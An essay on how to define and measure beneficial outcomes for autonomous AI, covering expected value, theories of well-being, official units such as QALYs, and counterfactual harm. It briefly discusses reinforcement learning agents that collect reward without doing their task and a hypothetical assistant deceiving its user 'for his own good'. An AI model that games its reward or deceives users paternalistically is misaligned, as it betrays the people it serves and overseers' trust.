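# How to define and measure beneficial outcomes for autonomous AI systems

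## The parts of an evaluation by outcomes

An autonomous system chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Examples include driverless taxis, delivery robots and software agents that book travel or edit code. Developers and regulators often call such systems beneficial or harmful, and they usually support these judgments by pointing to outcomes. Outcomes are the states of the world that follow from the system's actions, such as a parcel on the right doorstep, an injured cyclist or a quieter street.

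Consequentialism is the philosophical view that the value of outcomes is the only test of an act, a rule or a policy. Its best-known version is utilitarianism, which holds, roughly, that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* breaks the classic utilitarianism of Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick into eleven claims, most of them logically independent of one another. The only one a consequentialist has to accept is that rightness depends only on consequences. The optional claims include that pleasure is the only good, that everyone's good goes into one total, and that nothing short of the best available act is right.

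The main rivals to evaluation by outcomes are deontological theories, which are based on duties and rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) says that the most familiar of these theories forbid some choices however good their effects. In the standard example, a surgeon could save five people who need transplants by killing a healthy patient and sharing out the organs. If the six lives are all that is at stake, a simple count of outcomes favours killing the one. A deontologist would forbid the killing even if it prevented five other killings. Consequentialists can try to remove this disagreement by counting rights violations as bad outcomes, but a theory that minimises violations still permits one violation that prevents five.

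### The expected value formula

Most evaluations by outcomes rest on a single piece of arithmetic. An action can usually lead to several outcomes, so the evaluator multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

EV(a) = Σ P(o | a) × V(o)

Here *a* is the action, *o* is a possible outcome, P(o | a) is the probability of that outcome if the system takes the action, and V(o) is the outcome's value. The sum over all possible outcomes is the action's expected value, and the usual rule is to choose the action with the highest expected value.

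Suppose a delivery robot has to bring a prescription from a pharmacy to a customer and can go along the high street or through the park. The high street is quick but crowded. The park is nearly empty, but its paths are sometimes blocked. With invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

| Route | Outcome | Probability | Value | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High street | On time, nobody hurt | 0.97 | +10 | +9.7 |
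| High street | Robot knocks into a pedestrian | 0.03 | −40 | −1.2 |
| Park | On time, nobody hurt | 0.80 | +10 | +8.0 |
| Park | Late, nobody hurt | 0.20 | +4 | +0.8 |

The high street comes to 8.5 and the park to 8.8, so the robot should take the park, though only just.

### Expected and actual outcomes

Suppose the robot takes the park, a fallen branch blocks the path, and the medicine arrives late. The high street would very probably have been better, but the robot still made the right choice given the probabilities available at the time. *Instrumental Judgment and Expectational Consequentialism*, an online essay from Reducing Suffering, gives a starker case. A doctor can use a procedure that certainly causes 10 minutes of pain, or one that has a 90% chance of causing none and a 10% chance of causing 20 minutes. The doctor picks the second because its expected pain is only 2 minutes,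 but the patient ends up with 20 minutes of pain.

Philosophers disagree about whether the doctor acted wrongly. Some hold that actual consequences determine whether an act was right, so the doctor did wrong but deserves no blame. Others judge an act by its expected consequences and conclude that the doctor did nothing wrong. Expected consequences are the more useful guide for designing a machine, since a designer has only probabilities to work with.

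This raises the question of whose probabilities to use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a boy who feeds his sister rotten meat without knowing that it could make her ill. He could not have foreseen the harm, but anyone better informed would have thought it likely. A robot can be in a similar position. If its software puts the chance of hitting a pedestrian at 1%, the high street scores 9.5, which is higher than the park's score. If the developer's incident log supports an estimate of 3%, the park scores higher. A developer who had the log but never updated the software made a bad decision, even though the robot calculated correctly from the information it had.

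Actual outcomes are evidence of whether the predicted probabilities were accurate. One collision on the high street is unsurprising at a probability of 3%, and is almost no evidence of whether 3% was correct. Over 1,000 trips, however, a 3% probability implies about 30 collisions, so a count of 90 would show that the estimate was badly off. An evaluator therefore has to keep outcomes predicted before acting separate from outcomes counted afterwards. A planner, the software in a vehicle that compares possible paths and selects one, uses predictions. A safety regulator mostly uses counts, such as the number of crashes of a given kind per million miles driven. Predictions cover every option the machine considered, while counts cover only the option it took, because the outcome of the other route is never observed.

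### Acts, rules and deployments

The robot example concerns one trip, but engineers rarely make the choice for a single trip. They write software that will make it thousands of times, which is closer to choosing a rule.

Judging a single act can give a different answer from judging a general permission to act that way. A robot might save a minute by cutting across a private garden and do no damage, but if a whole fleet could do so whenever the expected benefits outweighed the harms, gardens would become regular routes. Rule consequentialists therefore judge an act by the rule it falls under, and judge the rule by what would happen if people generally accepted it. In the surgeon's case, they argue that a general permission to take organs would lead to many mistaken killings and frighten patients away from hospitals. Critics object that other doctors' errors shouldn't make this act wrong if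 this doctor knows there is no error here. The objection has less force against a fleet, because every robot runs the same software and so shares any misjudgement in the permission. A software update can also give every robot the permission at once, which makes "what if everyone were allowed to do that?" a практical question.

Someone who believes that only outcomes matter can still choose by rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a criterion of rightness, which defines what makes an act right, from a decision procedure, the method someone uses to choose. In *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, Hooker argues that consequentialists should prescribe a decision procedure in which rules dominate. A robot could calculate expected value before every turn, or it could follow a fixed rule to avoid the high street when schools let out, which its engineers chose by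 doing the calculation once in advance.

The level above the rule is the deployment, meaning the decision to put a whole fleet or service into use. *Safe, Ethical and Sustainable* (McDermid, Burton and Porter, 2023) works through a hypothetical city with 50 diesel buses that together provide about 250,000 passenger-kilometres a day. The council wants cleaner air and is considering replacing them with autonomous electric vehicles. The example compares mixes of vehicles and considers groups of passengers with different needs, such as people who would rather travel alone, families with pushchairs and disabled passengers. An evaluation at this level can also include effects that no single journey would reveal, such as those of mining for batteries, for which the paper cites an estimate of 15 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of lithium. The city could be better off not buying a service even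 if its vehicles made the best available choice at every junction.

### What the formula leaves open

The formula turns probabilities and values into a ranking but doesn't supply them. An evaluator has to settle five questions before the ranking is meaningful.

The most obvious part is what to value. The −40 for knocking into a pedestrian was arbitrary. If it had been −20, the high street would have scored 9.1 and won; the choice of route changes at −30. Any such number depends on a view of what makes a life go well, whether that is pleasure, satisfied preferences or a longer list of goods.

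An evaluation also needs a baseline, the alternative against which an action is said to help or harm someone. If the customer would otherwise have gone without the medicine, at a value of zero, the robot improves the expected outcome by either route. But if a bicycle courier would have brought it, at an expected value of 9, the robot worsens the expected outcome by either route. The park is a better route than the high street under both baselines.

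The third matter is the aggregation rule, which turns many people's gains and losses into one ranking. The customer benefits from a fast delivery, while the pedestrian gets the bruise and no benefit. If the rule adds the two together, a large enough gain to one person counts as making up for a loss to another. A different rule could rank the options first by the worst thing that might happen to anybody. Under that rule, the robot would go through the park even with the bruise at −20. The choice of rule is most uncomfortable when a crash is unavoidable and the only decision left is who is exposed to it.

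The choice between the two routes above depends partly on prediction. With the original values, the routes tie when the chance of hitting someone is 2.4%, and a few hundred trips are too few for a robot to distinguish a 2% chance from a 3% chance with any confidence.

The last part is measurement. A clock records every late delivery, but a collision enters the log only if a sensor registers the contact or the pedestrian complains, and the company may never learn of a bruise that develops overnight. A fleet's records can therefore make it look better than it is, even if nobody has lied.

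In *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, Card and Smith (2020) study machine-learning systems that make decisions about people. They regard consequentialism as a powerful basis for criticising how the field defines fair outcomes, but accept that it may offer no workable way to choose actions because of the combined problems of uncertainty, subjectivity and aggregation. This seems about right for autonomous systems too, since the arithmetic is simple and nearly all the disagreement is about its inputs.

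### From Bentham to reinforcement learning

The idea of doing ethics as a sum goes back to Bentham's *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), which lists seven circumstances that determine the value of a pleasure or pain: its intensity, duration, certainty, nearness in time, fecundity (the chance that more of the same follows), purity (the chance that the opposite does not follow) and extent (the number of people it reaches). The evaluator adds up one person's pleasures from the act, subtracts the pains, does the same for everyone else whose interests are affected, and takes the overall balance. Certainty corresponds to probability in the modern formula, and extent brings in other people. Bentham did not expect anyone to follow the full procedure before every judgement, but he thought it should be kept in view, because a judgement is more exact the closer it comes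 to that procedure.

The first programs to carry out the sum came a little over two centuries later. Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen presented one at a 2005 symposium on machine ethics and named it Jeremy, after Bentham. The symposium's contents list also includes the Utilibot Project, a mobile robot designed on utilitarian lines (AAAI, 2005). *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes how Jeremy works. The user enters the possible actions and the people each one affects. For each person, the user estimates how pleasant or unpleasant the result would be, on a five-step scale that the program converts to 2, 1, 0, −1 or −2, and how likely it is, which the program converts to 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. Jeremy multiplies the two numbers for each person, adds up the products for each action, and reports the action with the highest total.

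For example, a loud party might be very likely to be somewhat pleasant for the host and somewhat likely to be very unpleasant for the neighbour. It would then score 0.8 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.2. A quiet evening that neither of them minds scores 0, so the program Jeremy recommends the quiet evening. Jeremy always measures value as pleasure and adds people's scores with equal weight. The user has to supply the predictions, and the program doesn't check the actual outcome afterwards.

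Its makers thought that a machine could follow this theory at least as well as a person given the same information, since it would do the arithmetic strictly and impartially. But they moved on from the theory because simply adding up outcomes can justify violating one person's rights whenever doing so gives a higher total.

Heather Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, argued that much of AI research had adopted the same theory without noticing. Part of her case is that saying AI should be beneficial "subtly implies a commitment to a consequentialist ethics". If so, anyone who equates beneficial AI with ethical AI has accepted the greatest good for the greatest number as the standard and faces all the familiar objections to it.

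Wanting good outcomes does not make someone a consequentialist, which answers Roff's point about the word. Consequentialists hold that only outcomes count, while theories of duty can count them among other things. McDermid and colleagues adopt four principles from medical ethics, under which a system should benefit people, avoid unjustifiable harm, respect human autonomy and distribute benefit and risk fairly. Anderson and colleagues had already built a similar scheme into MedEthEx, the program they wrote after Jeremy. It advises a health worker whose patient has refused treatment, and it weighs harm, benefit and respect for the patient's autonomy. Trained on four of 18 possible cases, it derived the principle that the worker should challenge a refusal if the decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would mean either some avoidable harm or a large loss of benefit. So if a patient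 refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs, the program advises accepting his decision, although he will probably die. MedEthEx's designers plainly wanted a beneficial machine, but it does not always recommend the most beneficial act.

Roff's other argument, about reinforcement learning, is harder to dismiss. In this training method, software learns by trial and error to take the actions that earn it the most reward, a numerical signal that its designers define. Roff compares reward to pleasure, and the software's estimate of future reward to the good to come. Reinforcement learning and utilitarianism also share the instruction to maximise, so she considers the learner a "hedonistic act utilitarian". Some known failures of reinforcement learning then look like old objections to utilitarianism. For example, a program that finds a way to collect reward without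 doing its task resembles a person who maximises pleasure by playing a trivial game and neglecting their children.

Roff anticipates the objection that the mathematics is only mathematics, and replies that AI researchers inherited their idea of utility from economists, whose idea descends from Bentham's. But this shared origin does not show that the two ideas are still the same. A utilitarian counts everybody's well-being, while a learning program counts only its own reward, which includes other people's well-being only if a designer put it there. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) quotes Roff but makes a weaker claim, that reinforcement learning probably fits consequentialist theories more easily and that its fit with other theories is "less obvious". This claim is easier to defend and still matters in practice. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for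 RL-Based Moral Agents*, report that work on ethical machines has recently turned to reinforcement learning and sidelined the philosophical literature.

As remedies, Roff suggests constraining what a system may do, capping its reward, and giving it several objectives instead of one. Those objectives will eventually conflict, and she warns that averaging them does not guarantee the best result. Someone still has to decide how much of one objective to give up for another.

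## What counts as a benefit, and to whom

Deciding how much of one objective to give up for another requires some view of what makes a life go well. Philosophers use "well-being" to mean how well a life is going for the person living it, whether or not it is also useful or admirable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes three standard theories, which identify well-being with pleasure, satisfied desires, or the items on a list of objective goods. Perfectionists, who identify well-being with developing human capacities, usually count as list theorists, but their advice differs enough to need separate treatment.

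The choice of theory usually makes no difference. A robot that brings a man his antibiotics on time benefits him under all four theories. The theories give different results when he wants something that will make him unhappy.

Suppose Daniel asks his software assistant to enrol him on a four-year evening law degree, which he has wanted to do for years. Using his calendar and mood diary from two earlier attempts, the assistant correctly predicts that he will be less happy during the course and no happier afterwards. It could enrol him, refuse, or try to change his mind.

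### Pleasure

Hedonists hold that well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. A hedonist would have the assistant keep Daniel off the course. If the smoothest way to do that were to lie that the course was full, and he would never find out, a hedonist would not count the lie as a harm to him.

The best-known objection to hedonism, Robert Nozick's experience machine (1974), is an extreme case of this. The machine could give you any experience you chose, such as writing a great novel, for the rest of your life, and you would not know you were on it. Nozick thought plugging in would be a mistake, because people want to do things and not merely feel as if they were doing them.

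Hedonists can best reply by admitting that the machine is unattractive and explaining why people would feel that way even if only pleasure mattered. Someone who aims directly at pleasure tends to get less of it than someone absorbed in a book or a game for its own sake. People who believe that real achievements matter may therefore have more pleasant lives, whether or not the belief is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the result as a stand-off and warns against dismissing hedonism too quickly. That seems fair, but the hedonist reply only explains why people dislike the lie to Daniel, without showing that anything is wrong with it.

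### Satisfied desires

On the desire theory, people are better off when they get what they want, and the more strongly they want it, the greater the benefit. What they want only has to happen, whether or not they feel satisfied. Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (2014) traces much of the theory's influence to economists. In 1920, Arthur Pigou still believed that welfare consisted of states of mind, but he needed something to measure, and he could put a price on what people wanted. Later economists dropped the states of mind and treated satisfied preferences as welfare itself. Software companies have a similar reason to focus on preferences, because an assistant can log a user's choices far more easily than their enjoyment.

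The simplest desire theorist would have the assistant enrol Daniel at once. But people often want things that are bad for them. Heathwood imagines a man who longs for a slice of cherry pie, unaware that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. Desire theorists usually reply that the desires that count are those a person would have if they knew, and vividly appreciated, all the facts. On this view, the assistant should show Daniel his diary from the last attempt and enrol him if he still wants to go.

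Under this reply, an assistant may ignore what Daniel actually wants by acting on what he would want if perfectly informed. Similarly, James Griffin pointed out that giving him caviar now would do him no favour, even if he would love it with a better-trained palate. Heathwood offers another reply, which uses only actual desires. Eating the pie is good for the man in itself, but bad for him overall because the illness that follows frustrates many of his other desires, such as going on a hike. An assistant using this method would weigh Daniel's wish to study law against four years of wanting to sleep and see his friends.

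Adding up satisfied desires can also go wrong, as Derek Parfit showed with an imaginary addictive drug. The drug gives no pleasure, but its users wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for it, which they can always satisfy. If we simply add up satisfied desires, the addiction makes them better off. Similarly, a company that scored its assistant by the number of requests it satisfied could raise the score by making users crave things that are easy to supply. Parfit preferred to count only desires about one's life as a whole. That rules out the drug and supports Daniel's degree, but it leaves out animals and people who live from day to day. Heathwood's tentative answer is to count only desires for things that a person finds truly appealing, not things they are merely driven to get.

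### Objective goods

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a more basic objection, that desire theorists have the explanation backwards. Daniel wants to study law because he thinks it is worth knowing, but wanting to study it doesn't make it worth knowing. List theorists therefore hold that some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Reichlin (2025), in *The Desirability of the Good*, gives health, knowledge, autonomy, achievement, friendship and aesthetic experience as examples. The degree would bring Daniel knowledge and achievement but leave him less time with his friends, while autonomy counts in favour of letting him decide. A list theorist would probably have the assistant enrol him. But the list doesn't assign weights to these goods, so someone who gave friendship enough weight could reach the opposite answer.

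Critics call such lists arbitrary, and also elitist because they count things as good for people who neither want nor enjoy them. Reichlin answers with a test for what belongs on the list. Most people must want the thing most of the time, most who have it must welcome it, and the satisfaction must last. People who overlook its benefit must be able to come to appreciate it, and must miss it badly when they lose it. Health meets the test, although people hardly notice it until they fall ill. Revenge fails because its satisfaction is brief, and Reichlin doubts whether pleasure as such meets the test.

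The test makes the list less arbitrary, but it relies on what suits most people, and Daniel may be an exception. Some philosophers therefore adopt a hybrid view, on which knowledge or friendship benefits a person only if they also want or enjoy it. A theory of what is good for Daniel also does not by itself justify imposing it on him. Someone could be sure the degree was a mistake and still think the assistant should enrol him, because the decision is his.

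### Human capacities

According to perfectionists, the items on the list all develop or exercise capacities central to human nature, such as reasoning. A perfectionist would have the assistant enrol Daniel but refuse to write his essays, because the benefit comes from doing the work himself. The assistant would refuse even if Daniel asked it to write them and would be happier with his evenings free.

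Pain is the hard case for this view. Fletcher, in *A Painful End for Perfectionism?*, observes that a toothache exercises a person's capacity to feel just as much as a massage does, so a simple perfectionist would have to call both good. Richard Kraut suggested that pain is a sign of disordered senses. But pain in an injured leg comes from nerves that are working properly, and it can be just as bad as phantom pain in a missing leg, which comes from nerves that are not. Gwen Bradford instead explains why pain is bad in terms of practical reason, since nearly everyone aims to feel good and a person in pain is failing in that aim. Fletcher accepts that this fits most adults, but objects that a creature could feel pain without having that aim. Newborn babies may be like that, and their pain is surely bad for them.

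In *Problems for Perfectionism*, Bradford (2016) also asks why developing human nature should be valuable. She replies that defenders of every theory of well-being must answer this sort of question. That is true, but a hedonist who is asked why pain is bad can say that it hurts, which is an unusually good answer.

### Official units of benefit

Public bodies have to choose between road schemes, or between medicines, without settling any of this. They use a few standard units instead. For road safety, the main one is the value of a statistical life (VSL), which puts a price on small changes in the risk of death:

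VSL = what a person would pay for a small cut in risk ÷ the size of the cut

If each of 100,000 people would pay $142 to cut their own risk of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $14.2 million for one fewer expected death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives this value for analyses with a base year of 2025. The value for 2012 was $9.1 million, and it has increased because prices and real incomes have risen.

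Britain calls its version the value of a prevented fatality. Transport Scotland's *Cost per casualty by severity for GB (£) at 2022 prices* lists £2,411,659 for a death, £271,003 for a serious injury and £20,892 for a slight one, though its columns are headed 2023 prices. At $1.35 to the pound, the British figure for a death is less than a quarter of the American one. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's manual for appraising public spending, says the figure is not the value of a life. It also says such values are not for emergencies or rescues, which is a reason not to use them in a car's crash software.

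A single value per death treats a child and a ninety-year-old alike. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission proposed doubling the adult value for children, and a notice in the Federal Register (2026) quotes the economist W. Kip Viscusi's comment that there was "no sound rationale" for the agency's approach. Health bodies deal with age differently, by counting years. Their most common unit is the quality-adjusted life year (QALY):

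QALYs = years lived × quality weight, added up over each period of health

Quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) weight each year of life by the person's health. A weight of 1 means full health and 0 means a state as bad as death, so ten years at 0.7 make seven QALYs. Patients describe their health on a questionnaire, and a formula based on the general public's views converts their answers into a weight. NICE, the body that advises the National Health Service on which treatments to fund, proposed a new version of this formula in 2026, so the same answers could soon produce a different weight. Since April, NICE's standard cost limit has been £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY gained (NICE, 2026). Before the change, NICE predicted that the higher limit would let it recommend three to five more medicines or uses of medicines a year.

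Disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) count losses, so a successful policy reduces them:

DALYs = years of life lost + (years lived with a condition × disability weight)

Disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) measure lost health, weighting each year from 0 for full health to 1 for death. A crash that kills someone with 40 years left to live causes 40 DALYs. If the person instead survives with an injury weighted at 0.2 for those 40 years, the crash causes 8. The World Health Organization uses DALYs to compare the burden of diseases and injuries, usually without assigning them a monetary value.

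Life-satisfaction years, or WELLBYs, extend the idea beyond health:

WELLBYs = change in life satisfaction on a 0–10 scale × years, added up over everyone affected

Analysts ask people how satisfied they are with their lives overall, then estimate statistically how the answers vary with parks and jobs, rather than asking people how much a park or a job has improved their lives. The UK Treasury's 2021 guidance valued a WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, within a range of £10,000 to £16,000. When an MP asked in June 2026 about updating that guidance, the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, referred to the 2021 document, according to Hansard's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026).

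None of these units is neutral between the theories. The VSL depends on what people would pay and the QALY on which states of health the public prefers, so both are closer to the desire theory. *Life satisfaction theories*, a working paper from the Happier Lives Institute, argues that judging well-being by life satisfaction, as the WELLBY does, amounts to judging it by desires about one's life as a whole, even though the WELLBY looks closer to hedonism. For example, Daniel could be tired and miserable in his third year of law and still rate his life at 8.

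The choice of unit can change what a company fixes first. Suppose a driverless-taxi operator has time for only one of two software updates. One would prevent a crushed leg that lowers the victim's quality weight by 0.2 for ten years. The other would prevent 20 sprained necks, each of which lowers the weight by 0.2 for two weeks. The health effects are invented, but the money values are the official British ones for a serious and a slight injury.

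| Update | Injuries prevented | Value in pounds | QALYs gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier braking at junctions | 1 crushed leg | £271,003 | 2.0 |
| Gentler stops in traffic | 20 sprained necks | £417,840 | 0.15 |

Preventing the sprained necks is worth more in pounds, but preventing the crushed leg gains 13 times as many QALYs. The rankings differ because the official value in pounds for a serious injury is an average that includes many people who recover fully, while the QALY calculation uses the ten years this victim would suffer. If the leg healed in six months, preventing the injury would gain only 0.1 QALYs, and preventing the sprained necks would be worth more by either measure.

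### Attempts to measure benefit from AI

Most AI products affect more than health and safety, so several groups have proposed broader measures. An early one was IEEE 7010, a standard published in 2020 by the engineers' association IEEE. Developers who follow it identify the people a system affects, choose indicators in areas such as health, work, community and life satisfaction, and use data on those indicators to improve the system. The standard has no pass mark. Developers still have to work out whether their product caused a change in loneliness, for example, and how much added loneliness a gain in health would justify.

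*Evaluating Metrics for Impact Quantification* (Jenkins and Nericcio, 2023), a report from California Polytechnic State University, criticizes the usual principles of AI ethics, such as fairness and transparency, for lacking concrete metrics. It starts from the capabilities approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, which assesses well-being by what people are able to do and be. An evaluator picks the capabilities that matter in a field, finds a metric for each and enters the results on a "Human Impact Scorecard".

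In one case, Jenkins and Nericcio describe a hospital officer choosing between two programs that detect diabetic eye disease from retina scans. One program might raise more false alarms, and the other might miss more patients. The officer needs to know what each kind of error does to people, whether through unnecessary treatment or treatment that comes too late. Error rates alone can't show this, and an expert told Jenkins and Nericcio that nobody can say which kind of output will cause which kind of damage. A scorecard with several measures also leaves the officer to decide how much each one matters relative to the others.

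Tan Zhi-Xuan and co-authors make a more basic criticism in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They argue that people's preferences, which AI developers commonly treat as the target, leave out too much to stand in for values. A record of Daniel's choices shows that he picked law over sleep but not why, and he may have no single scale on which to compare the two. They propose that a system should meet standards that suit its social role and that the people it affects have negotiated. An assistant might then behave like a good careers adviser, who would warn Daniel frankly and then help him apply. An evaluator would measure how well the assistant keeps to that role. What the standards should be and what to do if negotiations fail remain open questions.

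*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) criticizes AI safety work for concentrating on preventing harm, much as psychology once concentrated on illness. It calls for systems that stay safe and also actively support human and ecological flourishing. For people, flourishing covers physical and mental health, life satisfaction, meaning and purpose, character and close relationships.

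The obvious danger is paternalism, so Laukkonen and colleagues say that users and communities should set the goals themselves. Daniel could authorise his assistant to hold him to his studies or protect his sleep, but the company could not choose either goal for him. This rule is sensible for decisions that affect only Daniel, but it helps less when his goals would damage the environment, which the system should also support under the definition.

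The proposal leaves a large gap by deferring the exact target to later research. Developers can measure how often a model refuses harmful requests, a rate that Laukkonen and colleagues say has risen from almost zero in early language models to more than 97%. It is much harder to establish whether a year of conversations has left someone with closer friendships, so a developer may settle for a proxy measure, such as clicks of approval, that can rise while friendships suffer.

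### Whose benefit counts

All four proposals also need a rule about whose lives to include. A taxi company that relies on passenger ratings won't hear from the cyclist its car forced into the kerb. HM Treasury tells appraisers to count a project's effects on UK society as a whole, not just on the organisation running it, which would include the cyclist. But it defines social value as value to UK residents, which excludes injuries to foreign miners who dig lithium for the taxi's battery. It does ask appraisers to consider significant emissions produced abroad. The aggregation rule covers how to weigh the passenger's gain against the cyclist's loss.

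People in the future count for less under the standard rules. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) sets a yearly discount rate of 3.5% for the first 30 years:

3.5% = 0.5% for impatience + 1% for the risk of catastrophe + 2% for expected growth in incomes

The last part reflects the idea that an extra pound matters less to richer people. At this rate, a £100 benefit in 30 years counts as £35.63 today. An extra year of life doesn't lose value as incomes rise, so the guidance discounts health at only 1.5%, and a £100 health benefit in 30 years counts as £63.98. Only the 0.5% for impatience makes a benefit count for less simply because it comes later. For projects that run beyond 50 years, appraisers have to repeat the calculation without it. The Treasury has published an independent review of its approach and a response, *Green Book Discount Rate Review 2026*, so these rates may change.

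Hedonism easily includes animals, because many of them can feel pain. If a robot lawnmower injures a hedgehog, a hedonist counts the harm directly, but the standard QALY and VSL figures cover only people. HM Treasury asks appraisers to consider the welfare of wild and domesticated animals, but the instruction does not include a monetary value for it.

Whether the AI system itself can benefit is the least settled question. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) argues that some existing systems may already have well-being. It focuses on language agents, which add memory, observation and planning to a language model. In Smallville, a simulated town that researchers built in 2023, one such agent had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident and asked what activities they would like. Many philosophers hold that desiring something means being disposed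 to act in ways that would bring it about. If they are right, the agent wanted the party, and a successful party was good for it according to the desire theory, which holds that getting what you want is good for you.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini don't claim to have proved this, and on some theories, desire requires a capacity for pleasure that the agent may lack. Heathwood's distinction between finding something appealing and merely being driven to get it would probably exclude the agent too. Anyone who rejects that distinction and counts every satisfied goal faces a larger version of Parfit's drug problem, because a company could increase the total benefit it produces by running a million copies of an agent that wants only to plan parties in a fictional town.

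## Harm and benefit compared with what would have happened otherwise

Units such as the QALY measure how well a life goes. To judge whether a machine made that life better or worse, an evaluator also has to know how it would have gone otherwise. Under the most widely accepted definition of harm, the counterfactual comparative account, an action harms a person overall if she would have been better off had nobody performed it, and benefits her if she would have been worse off.

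The account doesn't specify what would have happened instead. A surgeon who decides against operating might prescribe tablets, refer the patient to a colleague or do nothing. The evaluator has to pick one of these as the baseline, and the verdict can change with the choice, as it did for the delivery robot when the alternative was a bicycle courier. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) therefore compares every action with a specified default action. To measure the harm a drug does, the default might be a placebo. For suspected negligence, it would be what a doctor following standard practice would have done.

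### A formula for harm and benefit

The formula that Richens and colleagues propose requires a causal model, a set of equations that predicts what would happen to the same person under each action. The model holds fixed everything about the person that the action cannot affect, including things nobody has observed. Harm and benefit are then:

h = average of max(0, U(default) − U(actual))

b = average of max(0, U(actual) − U(default))

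U stands for utility, the value of an outcome to the person affected. The "max" turns negative numbers into zero, so someone who ends up worse off than under the default adds to the harm but not to the benefit. The average is taken over whatever the evaluator doesn't know, such as how a patient would have fared on the other treatment.

Richens and colleagues prove that the two quantities fit together neatly:

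expected b − expected h = expected U of the action − expected U of the default

For any one person, benefit minus harm equals the difference between the two outcomes, so average benefit minus average harm equals the average difference in outcomes. Someone who maximises expected utility is therefore indifferent to extra harm if it comes with an equal amount of extra benefit.

Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Of 100 patients, 50 would have died without treatment. Treatment 1 saves 30 of them and leaves everyone else as they were, so 80 survive. Treatment 2 saves 40 of the 50, but it also kills 10 patients who would have recovered on their own, so again 80 survive. (This assumes that a patient's chance of recovering untreated has no bearing on how the treatment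 works.)

| Treatment | Survival | Benefit | Harm | Benefit minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

According to Richens and colleagues, doctors consistently favour treatment 1 because it never kills anyone who would otherwise have lived, even though comparing survival rates gives no reason to prefer it.

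The same arithmetic applies to driverless cars. Suppose a fleet replaces human drivers in a city for a year and kills two people, and that human drivers would have killed an estimated ten, a figure that depends on the human benchmark. If each life counts as 1, the harm depends on whether the two victims are among the ten who would have died anyway.

| Fleet's victims whom human drivers would also have killed | Benefit | Harm | Net gain |
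|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| One | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| Neither | 10 | 2 | 8 |

In every row, the city has eight more living residents than if it had kept its human drivers. In the last row, however, two of the people who died would have lived with human drivers.

### Giving harm extra weight

A designer who thinks the last row is worse than the first can subtract a penalty. Richens and colleagues call the result the harm-penalised utility:

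V = U − λh

The number λ (lambda) measures the designer's aversion to harm. When λ is 0, V is ordinary utility. When λ is 1, each unit of harm counts double, so an action needs two units of benefit to make up for it. Treatment 1 scores higher for any λ above 0, since treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ.

The penalty can also reverse a decision that saves lives. If neither of the fleet's victims would have died under human drivers, the fleet's advantage is 8 − 2λ. If λ is greater than 4, a city following the rule would keep its human drivers and accept eight more deaths a year.

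Aversion to harm is different from ordinary caution. In another of the paper's examples, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return that averages $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a clever trade that adds a certain $10, or cancel the investment and return the $80. An assistant that maximises expected return multiplies by 20, which would turn a $100 loss into a $2,000 loss. One that penalises variability never makes the clever trade, and cancels the investment if the penalty is large enough, because it treats market losses as if it had caused them. One that penalises harm, compared with leaving Alice's investment untouched, either makes the trade or multiplies the investment, depending on the size of the penalty, λ, but never lowers her expected return.

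The paper's most practical evidence concerns aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. Richens and colleagues used a model of how symptoms respond to dose, fitted to data from randomised trials, and measured harm against taking no drug. The dose with the greatest average effect was 19.3 mg a day. With λ at 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. A lower dose could cut expected harm by 90% while losing only 2% of the average improvement. That trade-off looks excellent, although the harm figures depend on the model's assumptions about how the same patient would respond to different doses. A λ of 100 is also far too high for the taxi fleet, so a designer can't assume that a value chosen for one field will suit another.

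Richens and colleagues also prove that no objective that depends only on what actually happens can reliably replace the penalty. Under mild conditions, some change in the environment will lead a system maximising such an objective to choose a needlessly harmful action, meaning one for which an alternative causes less harm and is at least as good for the user on average. Retraining the system in the new environment with the same objective does not fix this. The proof does not show how common such changes are, and the result should worry only people who already think counterfactual harm matters in its own right.

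### Harm that would have happened anyway

Of every hundred patients, Treatment 2 also kills ten who would otherwise have died of the disease. Under the formula, these deaths don't count as harm, because the patients would have died either way. Philosophers call such cases pre-emption, since one cause does the damage before another can. In a standard example, Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so on the simple comparison the heart attack did him no harm.

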